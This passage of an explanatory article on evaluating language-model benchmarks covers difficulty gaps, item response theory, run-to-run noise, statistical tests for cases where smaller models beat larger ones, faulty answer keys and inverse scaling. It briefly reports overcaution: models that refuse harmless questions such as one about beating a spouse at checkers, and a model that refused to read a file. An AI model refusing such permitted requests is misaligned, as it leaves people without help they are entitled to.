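| AMC23 | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.109 |
| AIME24 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.137 |
| AIME26 | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.137 |

The gaps in the two AIME mathematics contests are about what chance would produce with 30 items. These gaps are still real, as Sun and colleagues point out, but they aren't evidence that anyone chose the problems badly. HumanEval's gap is almost five times what chance would produce. Six of the eight benchmarks with large gaps have 50 items or fewer, so the obvious remedy for most of them is to add items.

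The figures near the cut-offs are uncertain. The standard error of the largest gap is between 0.017 and 0.041, so AIME26's true gap could easily be below 0.10. One extremely hard item would also stretch the scale and crowd all the others towards the easy end. The scale runs from 0 to 1 between each benchmark's own extremes, so a set of school exercises and a set of olympiad problems could both count as evenly spread.

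The analysis also assumes that a single scale of difficulty fits all the models. Sun and colleagues tried versions with two or three abilities on the 15 smaller benchmarks, but most of those fits didn't produce stable estimates, so the assumption remains largely untested.

### Rewriting items to fill the gaps

BenchFill, the method Sun and colleagues propose, sets the target difficulty for a new item at the middle of a gap. A language model takes four existing items near that difficulty and rewrites each one four times. GPT-5.4 discards versions with wrong answers, and the 12 models attempt the remaining versions to measure their difficulty. The best versions become starting points for the next round. The search stops when an item's difficulty is within 0.01 of the target, or after eight rounds. At least three human experts check the selected item. One successful rewrite changed a problem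 about 6 black rooks on an 8 × 8 chessboard to one about 7 on a 9 × 9 board, raising its difficulty from 0.864 to 0.886.

The researchers added three items to each of eight benchmarks. This reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 33% on average, compared with 18% for three rewrites of randomly chosen items and 35% for three perfectly placed items. On a benchmark with 32 attempts per item, eight rounds of search could take about 49,000 model answers to produce one new item.

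They also tested whether the new items make progress easier to detect. They trained three models to improve at difficulties inside a gap, one for each of AIME24, AIME25 and AIME26. None of the three gains was statistically detectable on the original 30 problems. Adding one BenchFill item made all three detectable, while adding one item from the random rewrites made none detectable.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because most of the gain came from the new item. The reported averages imply that correct answers to that item rose by 23, 27 and 32 out of 32 attempts, while those to the other 30 problems combined rose by only 1, 10 and 2 out of 960. On AIME26, the model went from never solving the new item to always solving it. It could have improved at that level of difficulty, or only learned to solve one kind of problem. Testing several unrelated new items in the same gap would help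 to distinguish these explanations.

A separate experiment removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks to make their spread more even. The average rank correlation between each benchmark's ordering of the 12 models and their ordering on the other seven benchmarks rose from 0.890 to 0.930, compared with 0.895 when items were removed at random. Minerva-Math accounted for about 60% of the rise, and three of the eight benchmarks didn't improve.

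### How many items separate the models?

Items that every model solves, or that every model fails, can't help to rank them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *STEM*, looked for the informative items in between, using eight Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. They called an item simple if the smallest model solves it, difficult if even the largest fails it, and intermediate otherwise:

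| | Simple | Intermediate | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.8% | 20.7% | 52.5% |
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 59.6% | 34.8% | 5.6% |

These shares come from the models' published scores, not from counting items. The intermediate share is the largest model's score minus the smallest model's, which for GPQA is 47.5 − 26.8. This calculation is correct only if the largest model solves every item that the smallest one does. When Hu and colleagues ran the models on individual items, about 66% of GPQA's items didn't show a clean switch from wrong to right as the models got larger.

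Guessing also distorts the GPQA figures. GPQA questions have four options, so the smallest model's 26.8% is close to the 25% expected from random guessing, and most of the "simple" items are probably not simple. Correcting both scores for guessing widens the difference between them from 21 points to 28.

The share of informative items also depends on which models are compared. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 89.8% and the largest scores 94.4%. By the same subtraction, fewer than 5% of the items separate these two models, compared with 35% for the smallest and the largest.

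### Is an even spread the right target?

Someone choosing a model for a known job should compare scores on that job's mix of tasks. If 70% of the tasks are easy, 20% medium and 10% hard, model A is the better choice. On a benchmark split evenly across the three tiers, model B would score higher, with 61.7% to A's 58.3%.

Sun and colleagues defend an even spread of tasks across the difficulty scale only as a default when nobody knows where on the scale the models differ. They prove that it is the only spread that always preserves a model's average lead over the whole scale. But that average already gives every part of the scale equal weight, so using the theorem to justify an even spread is partly circular.

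A benchmark's distance from an even spread also depends on the scale of difficulty, and so on the choice of the Rasch model's curve. Squaring every difficulty would leave the items in the same order, but a perfectly even benchmark would then be 0.167 from an even spread, further than all but one of the 25 benchmarks. IRT gives equal intervals only under certain conditions, and *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (2012) warns that it is difficult to confirm that test data meet them.

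This can matter in school testing, where Bond and Lang found that plausible rescalings of test scores reversed the growth of a gap between groups of children in one American dataset. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar objection to Epoch AI's index of general capability, but says a different curve would probably change the details more than the broad picture. Squaring probably changes the scores more than most reasonable alternatives would.

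If the aim is to measure ability precisely, the best spread depends on the abilities of the models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the information in one item as

information = discrimination² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of solving the item. Information is highest when P is one half, so an item tells most about models whose ability matches its difficulty. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) adds that high discrimination helps much less when difficulty and ability are far apart.

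Designers therefore face a trade-off, which *a benchmark is a sensor* describes as one between sensitivity and range. Items of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of models well, and varied items measure a wide range less precisely. For 300 items that follow the Rasch model, the standard errors of a model's estimated ability are:

| | Ability 0 | Ability 1.5 | Ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items at difficulty 0 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
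| Items spread evenly from −3 to 3 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

An even spread of difficulty suits a benchmark that has to track models from weak to strong. A leaderboard for the best current models needs most of its items near those models' level, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that this level keeps rising as easier items stop distinguishing between them.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* provides a score that designers can use to check how well a benchmark suits a chosen group of models. The score compares how much information the benchmark gives about the group's range of ability with how much the same items would give if their difficulty were all at the midpoint of that range. A score near 1 means the benchmark is well targeted. The score is most useful for a group with a narrow range, such as top models, because almost any benchmark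 scores well on a very wide range.

### What to report instead of one average

The simplest improvement is to publish each tier's score and number of items, so that users can apply their own weights. When two models have close scores, authors can also report the mix at which their ranking reverses, such as 52% easy items for models A and B.

Authors who report a single overall score should state the mix behind it and show how the ranking changes under other reasonable mixes. *BenchScope* (2026) varied the weights of six whole benchmarks, rather than tiers, on a leaderboard of 4,576 models. Moderate changes to the weights replaced the top model 19% of the time. Dropping one largely redundant benchmark moved the leader to fourth place, although the overall ranking hardly changed. The top place is especially easy to change when there are thousands of models and some are nearly tied.

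*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes reporting a model's accuracy together with how evenly it performs across subjects. Evenness makes less sense as a measure across difficulty tiers, because scores should fall as tasks get harder. A model could be perfectly even while scoring only 20% in every tier.

Estimating ability with IRT doesn't remove the problem either. Zhou and colleagues point out that an average score depends on the benchmark as well as the model, so they prefer to estimate abilities that can predict success on other items. But when every model answers the same items, the Rasch model ranks the models in the same order as their total scores, so A would still come first on the 70/20/10 benchmark and B on the 20/30/50 one.

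## When a smaller model succeeds where a larger one fails, is it chance?

A model can lead another in every tier and still fail many items that the other solves. Chance alone produces plenty of these reversals. Suppose two models have abilities of 0 and 1 in the Rasch model, and each makes one attempt at 100 items of each of three difficulties. If their answers are independent, the expected results are:

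| | Difficulty −2 | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the stronger model is right | 11 | 37 | 24 | 72 |
| Only the weaker model is right | 4 | 13 | 9 | 26 |

The weaker model succeeds where the stronger one fails on about 26 of the 300 items, although the stronger model has the better chance on every item. A second run would also produce about 26 of these reversals, but only about three would be on the same items as before. Over three runs, probably no item would show a reversal every time. A reversal that remains when both models attempt the item many times is a persistent reversal, and it needs an explanation other than chance.

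This calculation treats every answer as an independent random draw, which real answers may not be. A 50% success rate on medium items could mean that a model solves each item half the time, or that it always solves half of them and always fails the rest. Most reversals would disappear on a second run in the first case, and all of them would recur in the second.

### Fifty copies of each model

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, separated luck from real differences by training many copies of the same models. They used BERT, an early language model that developers pretrain on a large body of text and then fine-tune, or train further, for one task. They pretrained ten copies of each of five sizes, from Mini, with 4 layers, to Large, with 24. Each copy of a given size had a different random seed, which set the starting parameters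 and the order of the training data. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks, again with different seeds, which gave 50 models of each size per task. Most of their results concern MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Comparing one model of each size would have been misleading. Large did worse than Base, the next size down, on 4.5% of MNLI items and better on 7%. But two Base models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed disagreed on about 8% of items, so each beat the other on about 4%. Nearly all of Large's apparent failures could therefore be noise. These disagreements barely affected overall accuracy, which had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 points between copies, because gains on some items cancelled losses on others.

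Zhong and colleagues therefore measured how often the copies of each size solved each item, and looked for items that the Large copies solved less often than the Mini copies. Some of these differences would still be luck, so they built a shuffled baseline to estimate how many. They put five of the ten Mini copies and five of the ten Large copies in one group, and the remaining ten copies in another. Because both groups have the same mix of sizes, their expected accuracy is the same on every item, and any difference between them is luck.

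The baseline works because it produces at least as many false reversals, on average, as the real comparison does. Take an item on which Large is truly as good as Mini. Luck is then equally likely to put Mini 40 points ahead in the real comparison and one group 40 points behind in the shuffled one. If Large is truly better, its advantage makes a false reversal less likely in the real comparison but cancels out in the shuffled one. Subtracting the shuffled count from the real count therefore removes at least all the expected false reversals, and what remains is a lower bound on the true ones:

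| Mini's lead over Large on an MNLI item | Real comparison | Shuffled baseline | Lower bound on true reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40 points | 4.22% of items | 0.35% | 3.87% |
| At least 90 points | 0.91% | almost 0 | 0.91% |
| 100 points | 0.48% | almost 0 | 0.48% |

Large was therefore truly worse than Mini on at least about 4% of MNLI items, even though its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. The researchers estimate that picking the threshold with the highest bound exaggerates the result by a tenth at most. The five fine-tuned versions of each pretrained copy are not independent, so they merged each set of five into one before calculating these figures. Treating all 50 versions as independent would have given 6%. Across the three tasks, the bound ranged from 1% to 4%.

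The usual alternative is to test each item separately and correct for the number of tests. With ten pretrained copies of each size, this gave a bound of 1.9%, compared with 4.0% from the shuffled baseline. With two copies of each size, it gave zero, while the baseline still gave 1.9%. Two copies can't provide strong evidence about any single item, but the baseline pools weak evidence from the whole dataset. The baseline estimates how many items truly reverse, but it doesn't identify which ones.

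Wrong answer keys could also produce these reversals. To check, one of the researchers examined items on which Mini led by at least 90 points, shuffled together with ordinary items so that the researcher didn't know which were which. On MNLI, the label was correct for 66% of the reversed items and 86% of the ordinary ones. On the other two tasks, the figures were 55% against 88% and 60% against 87%. Faulty and debatable labels were more common among the reversals but didn't account for most of them. A second researcher repeated the check and reached the same conclusion.

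The samples were small, roughly 50 items of each kind per task, so each percentage could be off by about 13 points. The check also covered only the most extreme reversals, which were less than 1% of MNLI. The researchers saw no pattern among the reversals with correct labels.

### Repeated answers and retrained copies

Hardly anyone can pretrain ten copies of a current model. Most evaluators can only ask the same model the same question again, which shows how much its answers vary between runs, not how much they would vary if it were pretrained again. A fine-tuned BERT model gives practically the same answer every time, so two Base copies that disagree on 8% of items would still disagree on them when rerun, even though the copies have the same size and training data.

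A persistent reversal between two released models is therefore evidence about those two models only, and showing that size is responsible requires several separately trained models of each size. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, also warns against treating the two kinds of repeat as interchangeable. Among models that differed only in their training seed, significant score differences were more common than chance would predict on one set of questions and less common on another.

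Developers may not have to repeat all the training. In BERT, fine-tuning seeds caused two to eight times as much variance as pretraining seeds, so repeating only fine-tuning, which takes less compute, would have captured most of the noise. It is unclear whether this holds for current models. Outsiders can check whether small models succeed where large ones fail on the same items in several model families. This is a weaker test, because models in a family often differ in training as well as size.

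### How much answers change between runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, a model should always give the same answer, but small rounding differences in the computation can still change it. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 items at temperature zero. About 1.3% of the items changed between right and wrong, while overall accuracy moved by 0.02 points. Changing the hardware or the software that ran the model changed 2.4–2.8% of the items.

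Agents vary more, because a small early difference can change the steps that follow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which require fixing real software. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't make scores more stable. One agent, using DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times.

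The share of items with mixed results differs widely between benchmarks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems, and *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) did the same with ten models on 28 tasks that involve particle physics software:

| Items | Models | Runs | Items with both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics software | Average of 10 | 5 | 17.5% |
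| Programming problems | Average of 16 | 5 | 20.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 37.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.3 | 10 | 53% |

Luck can cause many reversals on SWE-bench Verified but fewer on the programming problems, where models usually pass or fail the same problem every time. But five identical results don't prove that the sixth will match, because a model with a 90% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will pass five times in a row 59% of the time.

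Wang gives a rule of thumb for how often two runs of the same model differ. If the model's accuracy is *p*, the runs will differ on about *p* × (1 − *p*) of the items, which is 25% at an accuracy of 50% and 9% at 90%. The rule assumes a particular spread of success rates across items, and it can overstate the noise. For DeepSWE-preview, the same assumption predicts mixed results on 46% of tasks in five runs, but the actual figure was 37%.

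The higher-scoring model on a task can change from one run to the next. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 and a Gemini model 0.10 in the first of three runs. In the last run, Qwen scored 0.10 and Gemini 0.70.

The amount of noise also differs between tiers of a graded benchmark. Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, ran GPT-4o 100 times on each of 41 data science questions. In all but one type of task, its scores became less consistent from easy to hard, and on some medium and hard questions a single run was about as likely to fail as to succeed. GPT-4o is an old model, and a stronger one would probably be more consistent on those questions and less consistent on harder ones, since luck matters most where the chance of success is near 50%.

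Luck can also affect a whole run at once. In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models extract details of 60 exam questions from a document, three times each. GLM-5.1 made no mistakes in two runs but refused to read the file in the third. If evaluators had compared it with another model on that run alone, GLM-5.1 would have seemed to lose on every question the other got right, for a reason unrelated to the questions. Evaluators should therefore report refusals, time-outs and crashes separately from wrong answers.

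### Comparing models on the same items

Total scores are much steadier than results on individual items, but they can still put close models in the wrong order. *Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) ran eight models three times on mathematics problems, and 10 of 12 single-run rankings had at least one pair of models reversed. In the programming study by Zhou, Wen and colleagues, even five runs weren't enough to separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

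A paired comparison makes better use of the same data by setting aside the items on which two models agree and testing whether one model answers more of the rest correctly. This is McNemar's test, which Kübler and colleagues use to check whether compression has made a model worse. In the Rasch example, the models disagree on 98 items, which split 72 to 26. Equally good models would each get about 49 of these right, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 times. One run is therefore enough to show which model is stronger overall, though it provides little evidence about any particular reversal.

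Zhou, Wen and colleagues calculate that unlimited repeats would narrow the margin of error on a typical model's score by only 14%, but Wang finds that repeats help much more when comparing two models. A hard item lowers both models' scores, so much of its effect cancels out, and most of the remaining noise usually comes from randomness in the answers. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant if their scores are treated as independent. Comparing the models item by item lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

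Small improvements still take many runs to detect. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the analysis of SWE-bench Verified implies that detecting a gain of two points takes about nine runs and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36.

### Do frontier models solve different tasks?

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested 16 models on 223 workplace tasks, many of which are misleading on the surface. In one, the tight deadline on a takeover offer suggests that the buyer thinks the company is worth more than the price. A model passes a task only if its answer meets every mandatory criterion, of which there are usually five.

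The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, passed 61 and 47 tasks respectively. Both passed the same 26 tasks, which is 32% of the 82 that at least one of them passed. GPT-5.4 passed 21 that Opus failed. Among the top eight models, 44 tasks were passed by only one model. Together the eight passed 51% of the benchmark, while Opus alone passed 28%. Maloo concludes that the models recognise different kinds of problem.

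Independent random failures reduce the overlap between the tasks that two models pass. *Models Solve Different Tasks*, a page on KWBench's website, argues that they would increase it, and so that noise can't explain why the top models pass different tasks. But suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 120 tasks and no chance on the others. It will pass about 60 tasks in each run, but two runs will share only about 30 of the roughly 90 tasks passed in at least one of them, an overlap of 33%.

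That example is extreme, and nobody has published how much KWBench results vary on each task. Maloo ran every model three times but kept only the run with the best total. The best and worst runs typically differed by one to three points. If luck on each task is independent, a one-point gap roughly implies that two runs of Opus would disagree on about five tasks, and a three-point gap implies about 46. Wang's rule gives about 44. Opus and GPT-5.4 disagreed on 56 tasks, so luck could account for a small part of their disagreement or most of it.

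The 44 tasks that only one model solved are weak evidence that models have special skills. If eight identical models each have a 10% chance of solving a task, exactly one will solve it 38% of the time. In a hundred such tasks, one model would look like a specialist on about 38 of them by chance.

The combined score of 51% has a similar problem, because the group gets eight attempts and Opus gets one. A fair comparison would give Opus eight attempts too. DeepSWE-preview's own score rose from 34% to 53% with five attempts. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), three answers from one small reasoning model solved nearly as many mathematics problems as one answer from each of three models. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) used a method similar to the shuffled baseline, redistributing stored results among models, and reproduced much of the apparent gain from combining lightly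 trained models.

Chance doesn't explain every such success. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) collected ten answers per question from each of nine models on 5,000 questions, and counted a model as right on a question only if most of its answers were correct. Choosing the best model for each question still helped almost as much as it had appeared to with single answers, so most of the differences between models on individual questions were persistent.

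The best evidence that the differences between models on KWBench are real is that they follow the type of task. Opus passed half of the tasks about people whose interests conflict with those of the person they act for, while GPT-5.4 passed almost none. On strategy tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 55% and Opus very few. Chance wouldn't usually produce differences that follow subject, but there are 15 categories, some of them small, and Maloo picked out the largest contrasts after seeing the results. Maloo also acknowledges that the data don't rule out the simplest explanation, which is that the models differ in a single ability, with some noise.

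Publishing the task-level results of all three runs would be a good start and requires no new runs. Ten new runs of each leading model would then show which differences persist. A full run takes 20 to 30 minutes, so ten would take three to five hours per model.

The scoring should be repeated too, because one model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges every criterion. If it wrongly rejects 3% of the criteria that an answer meets, 14% of the answers that deserve to pass will fail at least one of the five criteria. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that rerunning its main judge ten times never changed which models were in the top five, even though individual verdicts varied. Noise in the judging may therefore have little effect on KWBench's ranking but still change which tasks each model is recorded as passing. Judging the same answers several times would show how much of the variation comes from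 the judge rather than the models.

### A protocol for testing reversals

The first run produces a list of suspected reversals. Evaluators should then run both models on those items again, with the same prompt, settings and scoring, and leave the first run out of the analysis because they used it to select the items. Rerunning only those items saves money but misses persistent reversals that didn't appear in the first run. To find out how common reversals are, evaluators need to rerun the whole benchmark.

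The number of new runs depends on how large a difference they want to detect. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that luck would favour the smaller model at least this strongly if both were equally good on the item:

| New runs of each model | Smaller model solves all, larger none | Smaller solves 80%, larger 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.000005 | 0.012 |
| 20 | almost 0 | 0.0002 |

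Five runs can confirm a complete reversal, but a partial one needs ten or twenty.

A long list will produce some low probabilities by luck, so the next step is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted reversals that are mistakes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict than Holm's correction, does this by ranking the probabilities from lowest to highest. To keep the rate below 10% with 20 suspected items, it compares the lowest with 0.1 × 1/20, or 0.005, the second with 0.010, the third with 0.015 and so on. It then accepts every item up to the last one that is within its limit. If the five lowest are 0.0001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, and all the others exceed their limits, it accepts the first four.

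The accepted reversals may still depend on the exact wording of the items. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) found that paraphrasing the prompts could change accuracy on MMLU-Pro by up to 10%. Evaluators should therefore write several versions of each accepted item with the same meaning and answer, and run both models on all of them. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues) provides a way to estimate how many versions are enough.

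The sample size for this step is the number of versions, because 100 runs of one wording can't show how the models would do on another. If the smaller model beats the larger one on only one version, its success probably depends on the phrasing. Evaluators should also reword some ordinary items in the same way, because rewording can make a question easier or harder for every model.

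## What causes the reversals that repeat?

A reversal can repeat across runs even if the smaller model isn't better at the task. The answer key may be wrong, or the larger model may have reached its token limit before giving its answer. Evaluators should rule out these faults first, because they are easy to check and don't reflect ability. If neither applies, the larger model may do worse because of its size, or the two models may differ in training.

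### Wrong or ambiguous answer keys

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is B, but the answer key lists C. A strong model that always chooses B will never get credit, while a weak model that always chooses C will get it every time, so the reversal will recur however often evaluators repeat the test.

With many models, such an item shows a recognisable pattern, in which stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones (a negative discrimination). Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for this pattern in the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks ask which of several replies to a user is best, and the other three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. They fitted each item with a curve that has a ceiling *d* as well as a guessing floor *c* and a discrimination *a*:

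P(matches key) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

They fitted the curve twice, with the ceiling *d* fixed first at 1 and then at 0. The first curve rises with ability towards 100%, while the second falls from the floor towards zero. The item is suspect if the falling curve makes the models' actual answers more probable than the rising one does.

For example, suppose two weak models match the key and two strong ones don't. A falling curve might assign the four models, from weakest to strongest, a 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% chance of matching, which makes this result 52% likely (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9). The best fit for a curve that can't fall is a 50% chance for every model, which makes the result only 6% likely.

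The test flagged 874 of 19,164 items. GPT-5.4 judged the items after reading other models' arguments for and against each key. It considered 81% of the flagged items mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled, leaving aside matters of opinion. But 3% of the unflagged items is about 550, so the test also misses many faults. GPT-5.4 may share other strong models' mistakes, although removing its answers from the panel hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items.

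Some of the faults are obvious. In one item, the supposedly better reply about business etiquette in Japan claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Land and Bikel trace many faults to automatic labelling rules and to mistakes copied from older benchmarks. Other items have no single best answer.

The problem is much more common in some benchmarks than in others. The test flagged only 26 of 6,157 mathematics items (0.4%), but 112 of 349 (32%) in the hardest set of chat items from RM-Bench. Each of those chat items pairs a terse reply with a detailed one that contains a deliberate error, and the answer key always marks the terse one as better. A strong model may reasonably prefer the detailed reply if the error is minor.

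A flagged item may not be faulty. The test also flagged six of 165 items from GPQA, whose keys experts had checked. One is about which of four molecules has a certain symmetry, and most models that didn't choose the keyed answer chose triisopropyl borate. On such questions, weak models may guess while strong ones choose the same plausible wrong answer, which produces the same pattern as a faulty key. This would be a real reversal, so someone with the right expertise has to check each flagged item.

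The method also needs a large panel of models. With all 114 models, 98 of the 100 most suspicious items were mislabelled, compared with 90 when it used 29 models and 71 when it used seven. Evaluators who don't want to fit curves can instead look for items that the ten strongest models tend to miss. This worked almost as well, and 91.5% of the top 200 items were mislabelled.

When there are few reversals, it is simpler to have people check the items and the larger model's answers without knowing which model gave them. When Zhong and colleagues inspected their reversals this way, they found more faulty labels than usual, but most labels were correct. *Stands to Reason* (2025), a study of idioms, had annotators review answers that disagreed with the key, and none of those sampled from the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) turned out to be valid.

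### Cut-off answers, formatting and refusals

A model can also fail an item it is able to solve if it reaches the output limit, writes its answer in a form that the scoring program can't read, or refuses to answer. With the same settings, this can happen on every run.

Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, counted these failures separately from wrong answers. They ran three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models on 150 problems from MATH and 150 science questions from ARC. The prompts asked for reasoning first and the final answer last, so a model that ran out of tokens usually gave no answer at all:

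| | Limit in tokens | Answers | Cut off with no final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen on MATH | 2,048 | 450 | 49 |
| Qwen on ARC | 2,048 | 450 | 0 |
| DeepSeek on MATH | 2,048 | 300 | 5 |
| DeepSeek on MATH | 8,192 | 300 | 0 |

When the limit rose to 8,192, three of DeepSeek's five cut-off answers became correct and two became wrong. The same limit can therefore affect one family of models more than six times as often as another on one subject, and affect neither family on a different subject. On a graded benchmark, the limit will probably do most harm in the hard tiers, where solutions are longer.

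Scoring made an even larger difference. At the 2,048-token limit, the automatic scoring program put Qwen ahead of DeepSeek on MATH by 7.9 points. Yang and Hou then had three AI judges re-examine 164 answers that the program hadn't accepted, including some from the runs with the higher limit. All three judges accepted 118 of them. With those corrections, DeepSeek led by 6.9 points at the 2,048-token limit.

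Yang and Hou warn that the judges saw a much smaller share of Qwen's failures than of DeepSeek's. This probably didn't cause the switch, because 49 of the 53 Qwen failures that the judges didn't see had no final answer, and accepting the other four would have changed the gap by less than one point. But DeepSeek's new lead is smaller than the nine-point difference in cut-off answers, so Qwen might catch up or retake the lead with a higher limit.

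*StyleBench* (2025) found that smaller models more often fail to follow simple formatting rules, such as putting the final answer in a box. Strict scoring can therefore hide reversals by rejecting a smaller model's correct answers for their format.

Refusals can affect models of any size. RM-Bench includes two replies to "How do I beat my wife in checkers?", and both are refusals that treat it as a question about violence. If a larger model has learned to be more cautious than a smaller one, it may fail harmless questions like this on every run.

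Evaluators can find these faults by recording why each answer ended, reading both models' full answers on the reversed items, and rerunning cut-off answers with a much higher limit. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) sets a good example by recording cut-off answers, unreadable answers and server failures separately. It counts the first two as wrong, because the model did respond, and excludes server failures that persist after several retries.

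### Inverse scaling

Some larger models do worse because of what they have learned. Communications of the ACM's *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better* describes a study of sentences such as "few squirrels gather nuts". All the models had trouble predicting a plausible last word after "few", and larger models did worse. James Michaelov, one of the researchers, thinks larger models learn the link between squirrels and nuts more strongly, so they treat "nuts" as likely even when "few" should make it less so.

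Researchers launched a contest in 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find more tasks like this. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that it attracted 99 entries. Eleven won third prizes, and none met the standard for a first or second prize. The organisers had people check the answers, because a true-or-false quiz with its key reversed would also show inverse scaling. People agreed with at least 98% of the labels in every winning task. The organisers proposed four causes:

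| Proposed cause | Example of a winning task |
|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instructions | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake |
| The model imitates flaws in its training text | Given "if P then Q" and "not Q", conclude that P is false |
| An easier task distracts from the real one | Answer a question after the word "not" has reversed its meaning |
| Examples in the prompt are misleading | Judge whether a bet was wise when a good bet happened to lose |

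Many of these results changed with still larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. Accuracy rose steadily with model size on one task, and on the other six it followed a U-shape, falling at first and then rising.

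One tentative explanation is that small models guess because they can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, medium-sized models do the distracting task, and large models learn to ignore it. On questions with two options, accuracy might go from 50% to 30% to 80% as model size increases. The small model would beat the medium one only because guessing is better than being misled. Evaluators should therefore compare the smaller model's accuracy with chance before they credit it with a skill.

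With a single worked example in the prompt, PaLM's scores on the other four tasks became U-shaped or flat as model size increased, so some of the failures came from how the prompt presented the task. But on several tasks, the largest version of PaLM was still no better than the smallest, or was close to chance.

Newer studies find that larger models nearly always do better than smaller models in the same family. *SKILLVERSE* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge to assess models' replies to users, with programs to check rules such as word limits, and grouped the judgments by skill. It compared larger and smaller models within the Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 families. On average, the larger models did better on over 95% of the skills. The exceptions included keeping to a word count, using or avoiding given phrases, and writing in a strict format such as JSON.

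These exceptions are unusually similar to one another, although chance would probably produce a few among so many skills. To test the pattern on new tasks, the researchers showed GPT-4o the results and asked it to suggest other tasks on which larger models might do worse, such as formatting a bibliography. Larger models gained only 0.5% on average on those tasks, compared with 10.6% on tasks that GPT-4o suggested without seeing the results. This is better evidence that size helps little on tasks with precise instructions than that larger models consistently do worse on them.

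Small exceptions also appear in medicine. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared a larger and a smaller model from each of six providers on four sets of medical questions, and the larger models scored 8.7 points higher on average. DeepSeek's smaller model beat its larger one on PubMedQA, 77.8% to 76.0%, and on MedBullets by one point. The four sets have only 3,076 questions in total, so chance could easily explain leads this small.

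In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) claims a larger effect. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems (7.7%), by 28 points on average. The cut-off was a lead of five points, which is low because, with ten small and 11 large models, one model's answer changes its group's score by about nine or ten points. If every model had an independent 60% chance of solving a problem, the small ones would pass the cut-off about 40% of the time by luck.

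Hakim then asked seven of the models for brief answers to these problems. The large models' accuracy rose from 40% to 67%, while the small models' fell by only three points. Hakim concludes that large models "overthink" and that their longer reasoning introduces mistakes. If luck alone explained the reversals, the small models' accuracy would probably have fallen further, since the selection favoured problems on which they had done well. But answers were limited to 512 tokens, and unreadable ones counted as wrong. On multiple-choice questions, only the brief prompt asked for the letter of the answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from answers that were easier to score. A rerun with a higher limit, and with a request for the letter in both prompts, would separate overthinking from these scoring effects.

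### Longer reasoning that lowers accuracy

Many current models reason at length before answering, and their performance can depend on the amount of reasoning as well as on model size. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are, to which the answer is always two.

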